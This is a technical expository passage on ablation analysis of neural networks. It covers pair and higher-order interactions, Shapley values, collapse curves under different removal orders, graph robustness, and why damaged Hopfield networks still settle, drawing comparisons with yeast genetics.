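Geneticists have tried the same inference on a much larger scale, by deleting pairs of yeast genes and comparing the cells' growth with what the single deletions predict. The global map described in *Analysing the yeast complexome* covers most of the roughly 18 million possible pairs. Deleting both genes does more harm than expected for about 550,000 pairs and less for about 350,000. The extreme case of extra harm is synthetic lethality, where the cell survives either deletion but not both. According to *Prediction of Genetic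 Interactions Using Machine Learning and Network Properties*, such pairs tend to lie in separate pathways that compensate for each other, which is consistent with the first row of the table.

Pairs of deletions that do less harm than expected are harder to interpret. *A high-resolution gene expression atlas of epistasis between gene-specific transcription factors* cites evidence that they are more common between pathways than within them. Geneticists had expected to find them within single pathways, because once one deletion has disabled a pathway, a second deletion in it should change nothing. In yeast, less harm than expected is therefore poor evidence that two genes act in a chain, although more harm than expected is fairly good evidence that they are redundant.

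### Pairs in trained networks

Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy in their digit classifier by removing pairs of units from the first hidden layer, whose 20 units form 190 pairs. For each digit, they counted the images that the network classified correctly after losing either unit alone but incorrectly after losing both. Units 12 and 19 were the pair that shared the recognition of the digit 6. The damage from removing units 4 and 16 together exceeded the sum of their separate damages by more than for any other pair. Removing two units together can also improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate improvements. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 percentage points and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16.

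Counting image by image can detect interactions that cancel out in an average. For an image that the intact network gets right, the interaction is +1 if only the joint removal causes an error, and −1 if each removal alone causes an error and the joint removal does too. The interaction in accuracy is the average over all images. If 20 images out of 100 are of the first kind and 20 of the second, the average is zero and the two units appear not to interact. The count used by Meyes and colleagues includes the first 20 images but not the other 20, so it cannot show whether a pair is redundant on balance.

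In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort lists of numbers. Each had 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks, for a total of 20 components. Ye picked out the components with large training gradients but little effect when removed. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and removing the whole set lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that compares the whole group with one average member. For four components, the individual losses would add up to 12.4 points, which is still far less than 43.8.

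Results varied widely across the ten networks. In one, removing a single component slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing the components together cut it from 73% to zero. In another, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14, less than twice the single average. Ye also chose the components partly because removing each one alone did little damage, which made finding spares more likely. Large pretrained models contain similar groups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports eleven GPT-2 heads whose joint removal did almost twice as much damage as their single removals added together.

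### Interactions of any order

The definition for pairs extends to groups of any size. Let d(T) be the damage from removing group T, with d = 0 when nothing is removed. The interaction of group R is

I(R) = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) d(T), summed over all T ⊆ R

where |R| is the number of units in R. This is the *Möbius transform*, which *Faith-Shap* (2022) defines for any function that assigns a number to every set. For one unit it gives the single damage and for two it gives the interaction used so far. For three units it is

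I(ABC) = d(ABC) − d(AB) − d(AC) − d(BC) + d(A) + d(B) + d(C)

In the example this comes to 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = −1. The other non-zero terms are I(A) = 1 and I(BC) = 1. To recover the damage from any removal, add up the interactions of all the groups inside it:

d(R) = Σ I(T), summed over all T ⊆ R

Removing all three units therefore has a total effect of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) points out that no other set of numbers has this property for every R. The transform thus keeps all the information in the full table of removals.

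The three-way term is the change in a pair's interaction when the third unit is removed. With A removed, the B–C interaction falls from +1 to 0, because a spare makes no difference once the network has failed. With C removed, the A–B interaction falls from 0 to −1, because B no longer has a spare and is now in series with A. The sign of a pair's interaction therefore depends on which other units are still working.

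Testing pairs can also miss a dependence. If any one of three units is enough for success, removing one or two of them does no damage, so all the pair interactions are zero. The redundancy shows up only in the three-way interaction, I(ABC) = +1.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result by starting with everything removed and putting parts back. Its example is a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Knowing one or two inputs doesn't help predict the output, but knowing all three determines it. Some standard scores for pair interactions are zero for every pair in this function. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4, which look like ordinary pair interactions.

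Aghilar and colleagues propose recording the range of a unit's contributions across all contexts instead of a single signed score. They tested all 1,024 combinations of keeping or removing ten attention heads in GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" sentences. One head lowered the logit margin by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten in place, but raised it by up to 0.78 in other combinations. Pairs of three heads that copy the right name to the output averaged 0.17 for redundancy and 0.27 for synergy. Both scores can be positive because each comes from the most extreme context of its kind.

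Yeast genetics suggests how common larger interactions may be. *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* cites an expectation that three-gene interactions outnumber two-gene ones by 100 to 1. Three-gene interactions also tend to be weaker, according to *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019), which predicts how removing neurons in pairs and triples would affect a worm's movement.

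Weak high-order interactions are hard to measure. An interaction among k units combines 2ᵏ performance measurements. If each measurement has an independent random error of size σ, the interaction has an error of 2^(k/2) σ, which is 2σ for a pair but 32σ for a group of ten. A ten-unit network also has 1,023 interactions, too many to take in at a glance.

### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* reduces all those numbers to one per unit. It comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Let v(S) be the performance when only the units in S are working, and N the full set of n units. The value of unit i is

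φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S ⊆ N without i

The second bracket is what unit i adds to group S. The weights average this contribution equally over all the orders in which the units can be switched on one at a time. The example has six such orders. Switching on A makes the network work in the four orders where A does not come first, so its value is 2/3. B does this only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each has a value of 1/6.

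The values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every unit removed. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, list the other properties that make this division unique. A unit that never changes performance gets zero, two units that can replace each other in every group without changing performance get the same value, and the values for two performance measures add up to the values for their sum. Other averages lack some of these properties. The Banzhaf value, which weights all groups equally, gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 in the example, a total of 1.25 for a performance of 1.

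Shapley values follow directly from the interactions. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes the rule as sharing each group's term equally among its members:

φᵢ = Σ I(R) / |R|, summed over all R that contain i

For A this gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and for B it gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The sharing is also where information disappears, because the same total can come from very different terms. Compare the example with a network whose units simply add their contributions:

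| | A and (B or C) | ⅔A + ⅙B + ⅙C |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Single damages | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Damage from removing B and C | 1 | 1/3 |

B has a Shapley value of 1/6 in both networks, although it is a spare in the first and a minor contributor in the second. Someone who wanted a smaller network could delete B from the first without reducing performance, as long as they kept C. In the second, deleting any unit reduces performance, but the network keeps two thirds of its performance even when both B and C are deleted.

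Even so, averaging over combinations of removals can reveal effects that single removals miss. In the Space Invaders network, removing the "no action" neuron alone did almost nothing, yet that neuron had the highest Shapley value. The input connection that could overexcite it had a clearly negative value, although cutting that connection alone changed nothing. The connection was harmful when the self-connection was missing, as it was in many of the sampled combinations.

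### Digit classifiers with and without regularisation

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used Shapley values to study how training spreads work over a network. They trained digit classifiers with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons, ten times for each set-up. They trained some without regularisation and others with a penalty on large weights, based on the weights' absolute size (L1) or their squares (L2). They then removed combinations of hidden neurons by setting their activations to zero, and calculated each neuron's Shapley value for overall accuracy and for each digit.

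| 200-neuron network | 40 highest-valued neurons removed | 160 lowest-valued neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised | Accuracy falls to chance level | No effect |
| Not regularised | Accuracy falls to 50% | Slight fall |

Regularisation made the networks depend on a few neurons, more strongly with L1 than with L2, and many of those neurons helped recognise several digits. Without regularisation, the networks used more neurons, some of which helped with certain digits but harmed recognition of others. Dixit and colleagues conclude that unregularised networks are more robust to internal failure, which holds when the best neurons fail. If neurons fail at random, a regularised network benefits from the fact that most of its neurons do nothing, and it can lose a particular set of 160 neurons without any effect.

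To measure the spread, they turn the neurons' values cᵢ into shares and compute a normalised entropy:

pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ²  D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

D is 1 if all n neurons contribute equally and 0 if only one contributes. The three-unit example scores 0.39. In the digit networks, D fell as the hidden layer grew, and it fell further with regularisation. The digit 1 had the lowest D and the digit 9 the highest, so recognising a straight line took fewer neurons than recognising a loop with a tail. Meyes and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they removed single units from 20 networks. The damage to recognition of the digit 1 varied strongly with the unit removed, while the damage for the digit 2 was more even. Dixit and colleagues' 50-neuron networks also relied on similar sets of neurons to recognise digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

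They then compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. Without regularisation, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, and rose in larger networks. With regularisation, especially L1, it was high at every size. One explanation they offer is that every neuron contributes in a network with no spare capacity, whereas in a larger network a subset can dominate and grow larger weights. They did not test this explanation against alternatives such as the learning rate or the starting weights.

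A different property of the weights predicted importance better in the small networks of Meyes and colleagues. They measured how far training had moved the distribution of a unit's incoming weights from its random starting distribution. Across 400 units in 20 networks, removing a unit generally did more damage if its weights had changed more. In the original network, the weights of the four least important units had hardly changed. The two findings are compatible, since a unit's weights can change a great deal without becoming unusually large, and Meyes and colleagues measured importance by the damage from removing a unit on its own.

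The 50% figure for the unregularised networks does not show how the remaining 160 neurons kept half the accuracy. Some may have been spares that could replace the missing 40, or many may have been making small contributions all along. As in the three-unit example, the Shapley values cannot distinguish between these explanations. Dixit and colleagues note that detecting redundancy requires analysing pairs, which they leave to future work.

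### The 256 experts of Mixtral

Dixit and colleagues applied the same method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight expert blocks in each of its 32 layers. For every token, a routing network in each layer picks two of the eight. They tested the model on arithmetic with large numbers, recognising five languages, and naming capital cities. In layers 0 to 5, the same experts tended to matter for all the tasks. In later layers, the experts that mattered for one kind of arithmetic also mattered for the other kinds, but not for languages or capitals.

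Removing one expert in layer 1 lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer together made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant experts. The evidence is weaker for redundancy in the stricter sense, where two units can each do the same job, because removing all seven should have done harm if they were backups for one another. The model may hardly use them for these tasks, or experts in other layers may compensate for their removal.

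The researchers also ranked the experts by their value for arithmetic and removed them from the two ends of the ranking. They tested the damaged model on school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%:

| Experts removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-valued one | Slight rise |
| The 5 lowest | −4% |
| The 70 lowest | −14% |
| One of the highest | About the same as the 70 lowest |
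| The 40 highest | Falls to zero |

Removing 70 experts from the bottom of the ranking did far less harm than removing 40 from the top, so the number removed cannot explain the difference. The ranking also carried over from plain arithmetic to word problems. These removals compare only the two ends of the ranking, so they do not show whether ranking experts by the damage from removing each one alone, which takes much less computation, would have worked as well.

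### Sampling and its cost

Computing an exact Shapley value requires testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n units. For larger networks, researchers instead start from the intact network, remove units one at a time in a random order, and attribute each drop in performance to the unit just removed. Averaging over many such orders gives an unbiased estimate. For Mixtral, Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 256! possible orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

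Each order has 256 removals, so 1,000 orders produce up to 256,000 damaged networks to test. At the same rate, removing each expert once would take about 13 minutes, and removing all 32,640 pairs would take a little over a day. Testing the pairs would take much less time than the Shapley values took, and it would show directly which experts have spares. The 2.8 million triples would take about three months.

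A thousand removal orders are enough to find a dominant unit but not to rank the rest reliably. Suppose 256 units share the credit equally, and in each order one unit gets all of it because its removal breaks the network. Each unit's true value is then 1/256, or about 0.0039. After 1,000 orders the standard error is about 0.0020, half the value itself, so chance alone would produce a ranking that looks convincing. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

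Ghorbani and Zou introduced two shortcuts for image classifiers. The first is to stop removing units in a given order once performance drops below a threshold, on the assumption that further removals would change nothing. This reduced computation nearly tenfold. The second is to stop sampling a unit once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, this cut the samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000. The shortcuts let them rank the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a large image classifier. Removing the top ten filters lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

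The average over random orders includes groups of every size equally often, so half of the contexts have at least half the units missing. If a network stops working long before that, those contexts add nothing, and a unit's value depends on the narrow range of group sizes over which the network goes from working to failing. By contrast, the interactions defined above start from the intact network, so the low-order ones describe the effects of light damage.

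Sampling can also estimate interactions. *ProxySPEX* (2025) runs a model with random sets of parts removed, fits decision trees to the results, and uses the trees to identify the strongest interactions. In tests on words, sentences and image patches, it used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for n parts. At the upper end of that range, the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B would need about 5,000 runs, out of 2⁹⁶ possible combinations. The model kept more of its accuracy on history questions when ProxySPEX chose which of those heads to delete than when a purely additive method did. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the fitted effects in the deeper layers.

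The saving depends on the assumption that large groups interact strongly only where smaller groups inside them do too. Functions like the odd-number example violate this assumption, and *ProxySPEX* did worse on them in simulations. Its estimates therefore need checking against real removals, starting with the pairs and groups it ranks highest.

Those checks need random groups of the same size for comparison, just as single removals need random single units. For very large groups, it may be impossible to find a control that doesn't overlap the group being tested. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied a group of 443 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Pythia-2.8B. The group included more than half the heads in 17 layers, so no control could have the same number of heads in each layer without sharing some of them. The paper's control shared 222 heads with the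 group, and removing that control destroyed 90.5% of the ability being tested.

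## Gradual decline and sudden collapse

The full table of 1,024 removals shows all the damage that removing units can do to a ten-unit network, but it is hard to read. A *collapse curve* follows a single path through the table and plots performance against the number of units removed. The researcher removes one unit, measures performance, removes another without restoring the first, and continues until no units are left. One order of removal takes only ten damaged runs for ten units, so the method also works for large networks. The shape of the curve depends on the order, the wiring and the measure of performance.

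### The order of removal

Every order of removal starts with the intact network and ends with all units gone, so the results can differ only in between. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) removed 64 learned features from a model that predicts whether patients will die. Removing the most important features first changed the predictions more than removing features in random order. The difference was largest after 26 removals, when the average shift was 0.170 for the first method and 0.099 for the second, and it disappeared once all 64 features were gone.

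Removing units in random order shows how undirected damage affects the network. To find its weak points, researchers often rank the units by a single-unit score, such as the damage from removing each one alone, and delete them in that order. A greedy method instead tests all the remaining units before each deletion and deletes the one whose removal does the most damage. Deleting every unit this way takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 tests for ten units and 32,896 for 256 units.

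Even a greedy order can miss the worst combination. Suppose unit C contributes 0.4 to performance, and either A or B alone can supply the other 0.6. The greedy order removes C first and then A or B, which leaves 0.6. Removing A and B instead would leave 0.4. In a ten-unit network, the full table gives the most and least harmful group of each size, so a researcher can compare any order with these limits.

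Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, show how much the order of removal can matter. They trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. Ordinary training left about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer nearly unused. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the network spread the same calculation over almost the whole layer. They then deleted neurons from both versions without retraining. Tolerance in the table is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of neurons removed, up to 80%, scaled so that perfect accuracy throughout scores 1.

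| Order of removal | Measure | Concentrated network | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tolerance | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Largest outgoing weights first | Tolerance | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Greedy, most harmful first | Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Share removed with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Greedy, least harmful first | Neurons removed with accuracy still above 90% | 191 | 160 |

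The distributed network is tougher than the concentrated one in the first three rows. It is more fragile in the last two because the concentrated network has unused neurons that can be removed without harm. In the distributed network, removing the neurons with the smallest weights first works for only about 51 neurons, compared with 160 in the greedy order. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, also found a mismatch between size and importance for single connections. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth that mattered most for accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance.

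Removing the least important units first can keep performance nearly level where removing units at random would make it fall steeply. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) used a derivative-based measure to rank the MLP units of a model that predicts road collisions. Deleting the lower-ranked half reduced the model's score from 0.79 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting a random half reduced it to 0.53. With only 20% of the units left, the model did no better than chance with either method.

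### Slopes, plateaus and immediate drops

Simple wirings of ten units produce the basic shapes:

| Wiring | One random order | Average of many random orders | Most important unit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit handles a tenth of the cases | Steady slope | Steady slope | Steady slope |
| Any one unit is enough | Plateau, then a cliff at the tenth removal | The same | The same |
| All ten units are in series | Immediate drop to zero | The same | The same |
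| One unit does the whole job and nine are idle | A single drop at a random point | Steady slope | Immediate drop to zero |

The first and last wirings have the same average curve. In the wiring with only one working unit, that unit remains after k random removals with probability 1 − k/10, so average performance falls by a tenth at each step, even though performance in each run drops all at once. A researcher who plots only the average, and not the individual runs, could mistake total dependence on one unit for equal dependence on all ten.

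Averaging can also make sudden collapses look gradual in real networks. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) deleted random parameters from three transformers, using three random selections for each. Average recall of stored facts was 99.9% at first, 96% after 6.4 million deletions, 59% after 11.2 million and 19% after 14.4 million. At 11.2 million the standard deviation was 28 percentage points, so some runs had lost much more recall than others. Individual runs probably declined more steeply than the average.

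### A cliff in accuracy

Suppose ten units each add 1 to a total, and the network answers correctly only if the total is more than 6.5. The margin is the total minus 6.5. If the margin is also the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the only wrong one, it determines the probability of the right answer and the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

| Units removed | Total | Margin | Accuracy | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
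|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.70 |

Accuracy is unchanged after three removals and collapses at the fourth, yet every removal lowers the margin by exactly 1. The fourth unit was no more important than the first three. Accuracy can therefore drop suddenly without a sudden change in the mechanism. Testing pairs and triples of units would not reveal the coming collapse, because their interactions in accuracy are all zero, while every group of four has an interaction of +1.

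*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general case as A = P(Z > τ), where A is the measured ability, Z a continuous score and τ a threshold. How steeply accuracy falls depends on how many inputs have scores close to the threshold. If the ten units received ten equally common kinds of input, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, the same mechanism would produce a gradual decline, with accuracy falling by ten percentage points at each removal.

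The average logit margin, together with its spread across inputs, is therefore the most useful curve to plot beside accuracy. Loss is also continuous, but it can exaggerate a late decline. In the table, the first removal raises the loss by 0.05 and the fifth raises it by 0.73, although the margin falls equally each time. Accuracy for each class can show whether a gradual overall decline consists of separate collapses in individual classes.

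Some sudden collapses come from thresholds in the network itself. *Working Memory with Polychronous Chains* (2026) describes a network of 1,024 neurons that recalls a stored pattern as a cascade of spikes. In the paper's model of recall, the cascade starts only if a minimum fraction of the roughly seven spikes that support its first spike arrive. As more of the cue's neurons were silenced, recall declined smoothly, then dropped sharply once most of them were inactive. The score for the recalled pattern is continuous, but when the first spike is missed, the network also loses every spike that should have followed.

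In language models, the evidence for real sudden collapse is mixed. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers and tested the models on four-option exam questions. The Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45% to 55% of their layers were gone, then fell to the 25% expected from guessing. In models retrained briefly after the removal, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, through the same range. Without retraining, the loss also jumped at about the point where accuracy collapsed. The steady rise in the retrained models therefore does not show that the original damage was gradual.

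Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, argue that the sudden collapse is structural. They measured the margin between the correct option and the best wrong one at each layer. In Llama3-8B, the margin turned positive at layer 18. Removing layers after that point did little harm, but once the removals reached earlier layers, the margin stayed negative through to the output. Further training strengthened the margin when 37.5% of the layers were missing, but could not make it positive again when 40.6% were missing.

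They removed the later layers first, which complicates the argument because the earlier layers were then removed from a model that had already lost much of its depth. A change of sign is also a threshold that a steadily falling margin would cross, so the size of the fall at each removal would be better evidence. Barez and colleagues conclude from studies of training that the choice of measure explains some abrupt changes but not all, since some also appear in continuous measures.

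### Memorisation and selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used collapse curves to compare networks that had learned a rule with networks that had memorised their data. A *single direction* is the activation of one unit or a weighted combination of several. They shuffled some of the labels in sets of training images, so that a network could learn those labels only by memorising them, and then removed units in ten random orders. Networks trained on shuffled labels generally lost accuracy on the training images faster than networks trained on correct labels.

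The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 image classifiers with the same structure and training data, the five that did best on new images tolerated more removals than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to affect a part the network is using.

This seems to conflict with the results of Sager and colleagues, whose network withstood the removal of neurons better when it used more of them. A likely explanation is that their two networks performed the same calculation, so spreading it over more neurons reduced each neuron's share. Memorised examples, however, have no common rule, and a network that stores them in many neurons may lose some whenever it loses a neuron.

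Training can also determine where a plateau ends. *Dropout* switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%. The networks lost little training accuracy until about that fraction of units had been removed. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels declined much faster than those trained on correct labels. A memorising network can stay accurate under dropout by copying information to other units, but training doesn't favour more copies than this requires.

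These experiments also showed the weak link between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.095 in the digit classifiers and −0.428 in classifiers of small colour photographs, the latter mostly because of the early layers. These figures use the loss over all classes, so they are compatible with the severe damage to single classes that Zhou and colleagues later found. Morcos and colleagues replaced activations with zeros because replacing them with means did more harm in their photograph classifiers, the opposite of the typical result in GPT-2. Collapse curves are therefore comparable only if they use the same replacement value.

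### Damage in small recurrent networks

*Adaptive control of recurrent neural networks using conceptors* (2024) defines *graceful degradation* as a gradual decline in performance without a single catastrophic failure point. Recurrent networks do not always degrade gradually. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015) removed cells from sequence-prediction networks, then allowed the networks no further learning. A model inspired by the brain's cortex lost no accuracy with up to 30% of its cells missing, but the performance of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, declined rapidly after it lost a small fraction of its cells.

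In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks* (2019), Jarne and Laje removed connections, rather than units, from ten 50-unit networks trained to respond only when two pulses arrived together. They removed the weakest connections first. The output had deteriorated by the time 14% of the 2,500 connections were gone, and at 20% the networks no longer worked correctly. The decline was gradual, but the networks failed with the strongest four fifths of their connections still in place. Jarne and Laje also found that smaller networks had more trouble remembering a pulse over a long delay. They trained each size separately, so this result concerns how many units the task requires, not how a trained network responds to losing some.

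Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* that the order of removal made a large difference. Their networks received three stimuli separated by delays and were trained to identify the longest. Each network's memory was a *state-space model*, a recurrent layer of 50 units. Each unit multiplies its previous state by a fixed number and adds the new input. Low-numbered units oscillate quickly and high-numbered ones slowly. Lu and colleagues removed units in ascending and descending order, testing four trained networks on 25,000 trials at each step.

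When the fastest units were removed first, accuracy stayed high until about 20 were gone, but it dropped immediately and steeply when the slowest were removed first. Slow units mattered more because they can carry information across a delay. Removing any one unit caused no significant loss, and the two units with the largest individual effects were not part of the sequence of activity that marked the passing of time. Removing units only one at a time would therefore have missed most of the difference between fast and slow units. The units do not send input to one another, so damage could not spread through the recurrent layer, although it can in the networks of Jarne and Laje.

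How much damage a network tolerates also depends on the task. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (Thornton, Shey and Su, 2026) describes a recurrent network with a separate "reflex" pathway that has no memory. After 70% of that pathway's weights were set to zero, accuracy was 97.1% when the network had to copy a sequence, but only 10.3% when it had to keep a running total. Zeroing 10% of all the weights at random instead left the network with 65.6% accuracy, while a GRU, a standard recurrent network, kept 99.6%.

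### Hubs in graphs

The contrast between random and targeted removal is well known from the study of graphs, which are nodes joined by links. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, 2000) compared two kinds of graph, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links. In the other, called *scale-free*, most had few links and a handful of hubs had very many. The researchers measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest connected cluster.

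In the scale-free graph, removing 5% of the nodes at random did not lengthen the paths, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled their length. The graph broke into small fragments after about 18% of its nodes had been removed, starting with the most linked, whereas under random removal its main cluster only shrank slowly. The even graph broke up at about 28%, with little difference between random and targeted removal.

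Neural networks can show a similar contrast when they depend heavily on a few units, as in the regularised digit classifiers of Dixit and colleagues or in large language models that collapse after losing a few neurons. Some graph measures also help to predict damage. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) gives each connection a curvature, which in graph theory is typically negative for links that act as bridges between clusters. In image classifiers, accuracy stayed stable as connections with positive curvature were removed, but removing the most negative ones first could make accuracy collapse abruptly.

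However, a network can stay connected and still compute the wrong answer. In the ten-unit example, the six units left after the fourth removal are all still connected to the output, but the answer is wrong. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, acknowledges that robustness almost always depends partly on a system's dynamics, but it covers only the wiring.

Every neuron in a fully connected layer has the same number of links, so counting links cannot identify the hubs. Weight size is not a reliable substitute. Sager and colleagues trained one network whose neurons had outgoing weights of nearly equal size. Greedy pruning could still reduce it to 77 neurons at 95% accuracy, almost as few as the 70 the concentrated network needed. Graphs also have no counterpart to inhibition. Deleting a node can never open a new path between the others, but cutting a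 second connection in the Space Invaders network restored the ability to play that the first cut had destroyed.

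## Why a damaged recurrent network may settle, cycle or drift

A feed-forward network computes its answer once, but a recurrent network keeps updating, so removing one of its units can change whether it settles at all as well as what answer it gives. A network that normally settles on the right answer may still do so after a removal, or it may settle on a wrong answer, cycle through a few states forever, wander without repeating itself, or change so slowly that it only seems to have settled. A single accuracy measurement could be the same for several of these outcomes, even though they suggest different wiring.

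The *state* of a network is the list of all its activations at one moment. A *fixed point* is a state that the network stays in once it reaches it. A *limit cycle* is a sequence of states that the network repeats forever.

| Outcome | What the network does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Right fixed point | Stops changing, with the correct answer | Further updates change no unit, and the output matches the intact network's |
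| Wrong fixed point | Stops changing, with a wrong answer | Further updates change no unit, but the output differs |
| Limit cycle | Repeats a sequence of states | A complete earlier state comes back |
| Chaos | Never repeats a state | Two runs from almost identical states move apart |
| Slow drift | Changes too little per step to notice | A much longer run ends somewhere else |

If every unit is either on or off, a network of ten units has 1,024 possible states. Each state determines the next, so within 1,024 steps the network must return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself. Strict chaos therefore requires continuous activations. Hwang, Folli and colleagues (2019), in *On the number of limit cycles in asymmetric neural networks*, classified the behaviour of random on-off networks by running them from every possible starting state, for up to 20 units with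 most kinds of weights and up to 32 with the simplest kind. In larger networks, a cycle can be too long to observe in full. Kumar, Khina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Points*, cite a design in which n neurons pass through all 2ⁿ states before repeating one.

### Hopfield's energy argument

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a kind of network that always settles. Its weights are *symmetric*, meaning that unit i influences unit j exactly as strongly as j influences i (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), and no unit has a connection to itself. The units update one at a time. Each turns on (s = 1) if its input is above zero and off (s = 0) otherwise, where

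inputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + bᵢ

The proof assigns every state a number called its energy:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢ sᵢ

If unit i changes by Δsᵢ while the others stay as they are, the energy changes by

ΔE = −Δsᵢ × inputᵢ

A unit turns on only if its input is positive, which makes ΔE negative. It turns off only if its input is negative or zero, which makes ΔE negative or zero. The energy therefore never rises. A change leaves it level only when a unit with an input of exactly zero turns off, and the network eventually runs out of units if several such changes happen in a row. The network therefore can't return to a state it has left, and because it has finitely many states, it must stop at a fixed point.

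The argument holds only if the weights are symmetric, because the energy depends on the average of wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ, whereas unit i's update depends on wᵢⱼ but not wⱼᵢ. If the two weights differ, an update can raise the energy.

Simultaneous updates weaken the guarantee, because each unit responds to the old values of the others. The proof then uses a quantity that spans two successive steps:

L(t) = −Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ(t) sⱼ(t−1) − Σᵢ bᵢ [sᵢ(t) + sᵢ(t−1)]

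At the next step it changes by

−Σᵢ [sᵢ(t+1) − sᵢ(t−1)] × inputᵢ(t)

Unit i is on at step t+1 exactly when its input at step t was positive, so no term in this sum can raise L. Apart from ties, L keeps falling until every unit has the same value as two steps earlier. The network has then either settled or begun to alternate between two states. Kumar and colleagues note that symmetric networks with simultaneous updates can have cycles of length two but none longer.

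Deleting unit k removes one row and one column from the table of weights. The remaining weights are still symmetric, so the same proof applies to the damaged network. It may settle on the wrong answer, but it cannot enter a cycle of three or more states. The same is true if the unit's output is replaced with a constant, since this only changes the other units' biases. Down-weighting the unit cannot cause such a cycle either. Multiplying unit k's output by a positive factor α shrinks its outgoing weights but not its incoming ones, which breaks the symmetry. Multiplying unit k's own input by α as well restores the symmetry without changing the network's behaviour, because the input keeps its sign.

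If removing a unit starts a cycle of three or more states, some of the surviving units must influence each other unequally. Unlike removing a unit, cutting a connection in only one direction can introduce such an inequality into a symmetric network.

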